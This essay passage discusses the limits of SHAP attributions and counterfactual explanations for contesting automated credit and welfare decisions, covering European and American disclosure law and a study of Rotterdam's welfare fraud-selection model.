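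Attributions can help people find false entries, but an entry with zero attribution can still have decided the outcome, so checking the full list of data is safer.

**Overlooked evidence.** An applicant may have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, but the model cannot use this information. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that lenders should consider such evidence. They support this with a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the probabilities are correct.

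As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and a group of applicants all have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 15% of the decisions are wrong. The lender then learns from new evidence that half the group has a 95% chance and the other half 75%. It now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and 40% of its decisions are wrong.

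The principle still holds if the errors are weighted by their cost. A threshold of 80% implies that a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good borrower. On that scale, the new evidence reduces the cost from 60 to 47.5 units per 100 applicants. One practical difficulty is that applicants will mostly submit evidence that helps them. The lender also has no model for a job contract, so someone has to read it and use their judgement.

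SHAP values provide none of these three kinds of evidence. They describe one model, take the data as given and cover only the features the model already has.

### Counterfactual explanations as an alternative

For the refused applicant with a clean record, "with a high income, we would have approved you" is more useful than "income: −27.5". The first statement is about the decision itself, and the lender can check it by rerunning the model with a high income.

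The main problem is that many counterfactuals can be true at once. A rejected job candidate might have got an interview with another year of experience, a better result on a personality test or a different race. The employer decides which of these to mention. Huang and Grote point out that the best counterfactual for recourse is usually useless for contestation. Recourse requires features that people can change, but evidence of discrimination often involves features, such as race, that they can't.

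Software that looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision can miss grounds for contesting it. A job candidate who would have been invited to interview if they were white has grounds to contest the rejection, even if the software counts another year of experience as a smaller change. Ruling out discrimination also requires testing combinations of protected characteristics, since a model could treat white women and Black men fairly and still reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man. Three characteristics give seven combinations to test, including each one alone, and ten give 1,023.

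Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find data errors. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose recorded debt-to-income ratio is wrong. She would notice the error if the bank told her what ratio would have led to approval, but the bank might tell her about a different factor, so it would be simpler to show her the file.

One proposal is to let each applicant run the model a limited number of times, changing whichever inputs they choose, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. This would make it harder for a lender to avoid scrutiny by offering a convenient explanation. It would also cost money and reveal information about the model. In the two-feature example, four queries would be enough to reconstruct the lender's entire formula.

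In a refusal letter, a counterfactual is a better default than a list of attributions, particularly for someone who wants to apply again. But if the applicant wants to contest the decision, a counterfactual that the lender chooses has much of the same weakness as an attribution, so the applicant needs to be able to ask about other counterfactuals.

### Explanation or justification?

Even a correct counterfactual doesn't show that the lender is right to consider income. Górski argues that the law should require the lender to justify the result under legal and contractual rules, not only explain how its system reached it. People expect a judge's decision to set out facts, rules and an argument, not to describe which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have to meet a similar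 standard.

Some courts have accepted much less. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court considered it enough to disclose the general weights of the factors, without explaining how they affected the individual. Both decisions came before the CJEU's judgment of February 2025, which said the right covers an explanation of the result for the particular person. General weights alone don't provide that, so they now look inadequate.

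A better argument for a technical account is that a justification can be sound even if it doesn't describe how the decision was made. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" rules out such a justification, and detecting one requires technical evidence about the model. Górski wants technical explanations to support the justification, not replace it.

Under European law, an applicant who wants to contest a refusal seems to need to know both what the model did and why the lender considers it legitimate. American law requires lenders to disclose only the first. Under Regulation B, a lender has to disclose that the age of a car counted against an applicant, but the notice doesn't have to explain why it should.

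### When the model is only part of the decision

There is usually an organisation between the model and the person. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The model had 315 features and led to 22% of the investigations in 2019. The city stopped using it in 2021, and journalists later found that it disproportionately selected people from vulnerable groups.

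The researchers mapped how officials, data scientists and recipients interacted with the model, and identified five ways in which the process could cause harm. They then asked whether explanation tools could help, assuming that the tools worked as well as anyone could hope:

| Hazard | Could explanation tools help? |
|---|---|
| Poor or biased input data | Not enough, because people have to decide which data are appropriate |
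| Officials can't interpret the model's results | Yes, partly |
| Recipients don't know that a model selected them | No, because the city has to tell them |
| Complaints are difficult to make and come late | Yes, partly |
| The city investigates people again after clearing them | No, because the process has to change |

A readable model wouldn't have removed these hazards either, because even a logistic regression is hard to follow with 315 features. Counterfactual explanations did no better in this case, since those from one standard method changed up to 70 features at once.

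The study is based on documents about a single city, and Buszydlik and colleagues reasoned about the tools' effects without testing the tools on officials or recipients, so the count of two out of five shouldn't be applied to other organisations. Some conclusions don't depend on that count. Rotterdam didn't tell recipients when the model had led to an investigation, so they had no reason to request an explanation of the model or contest its output.

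Article 86 addresses part of this problem by covering the AI system's role in the procedure as well as the main elements of the decision. A welfare recipient could use it to ask who reviewed the model's selection, what other information the reviewer had and whether the reviewer ever overruled the model, none of which can be learned from SHAP values.
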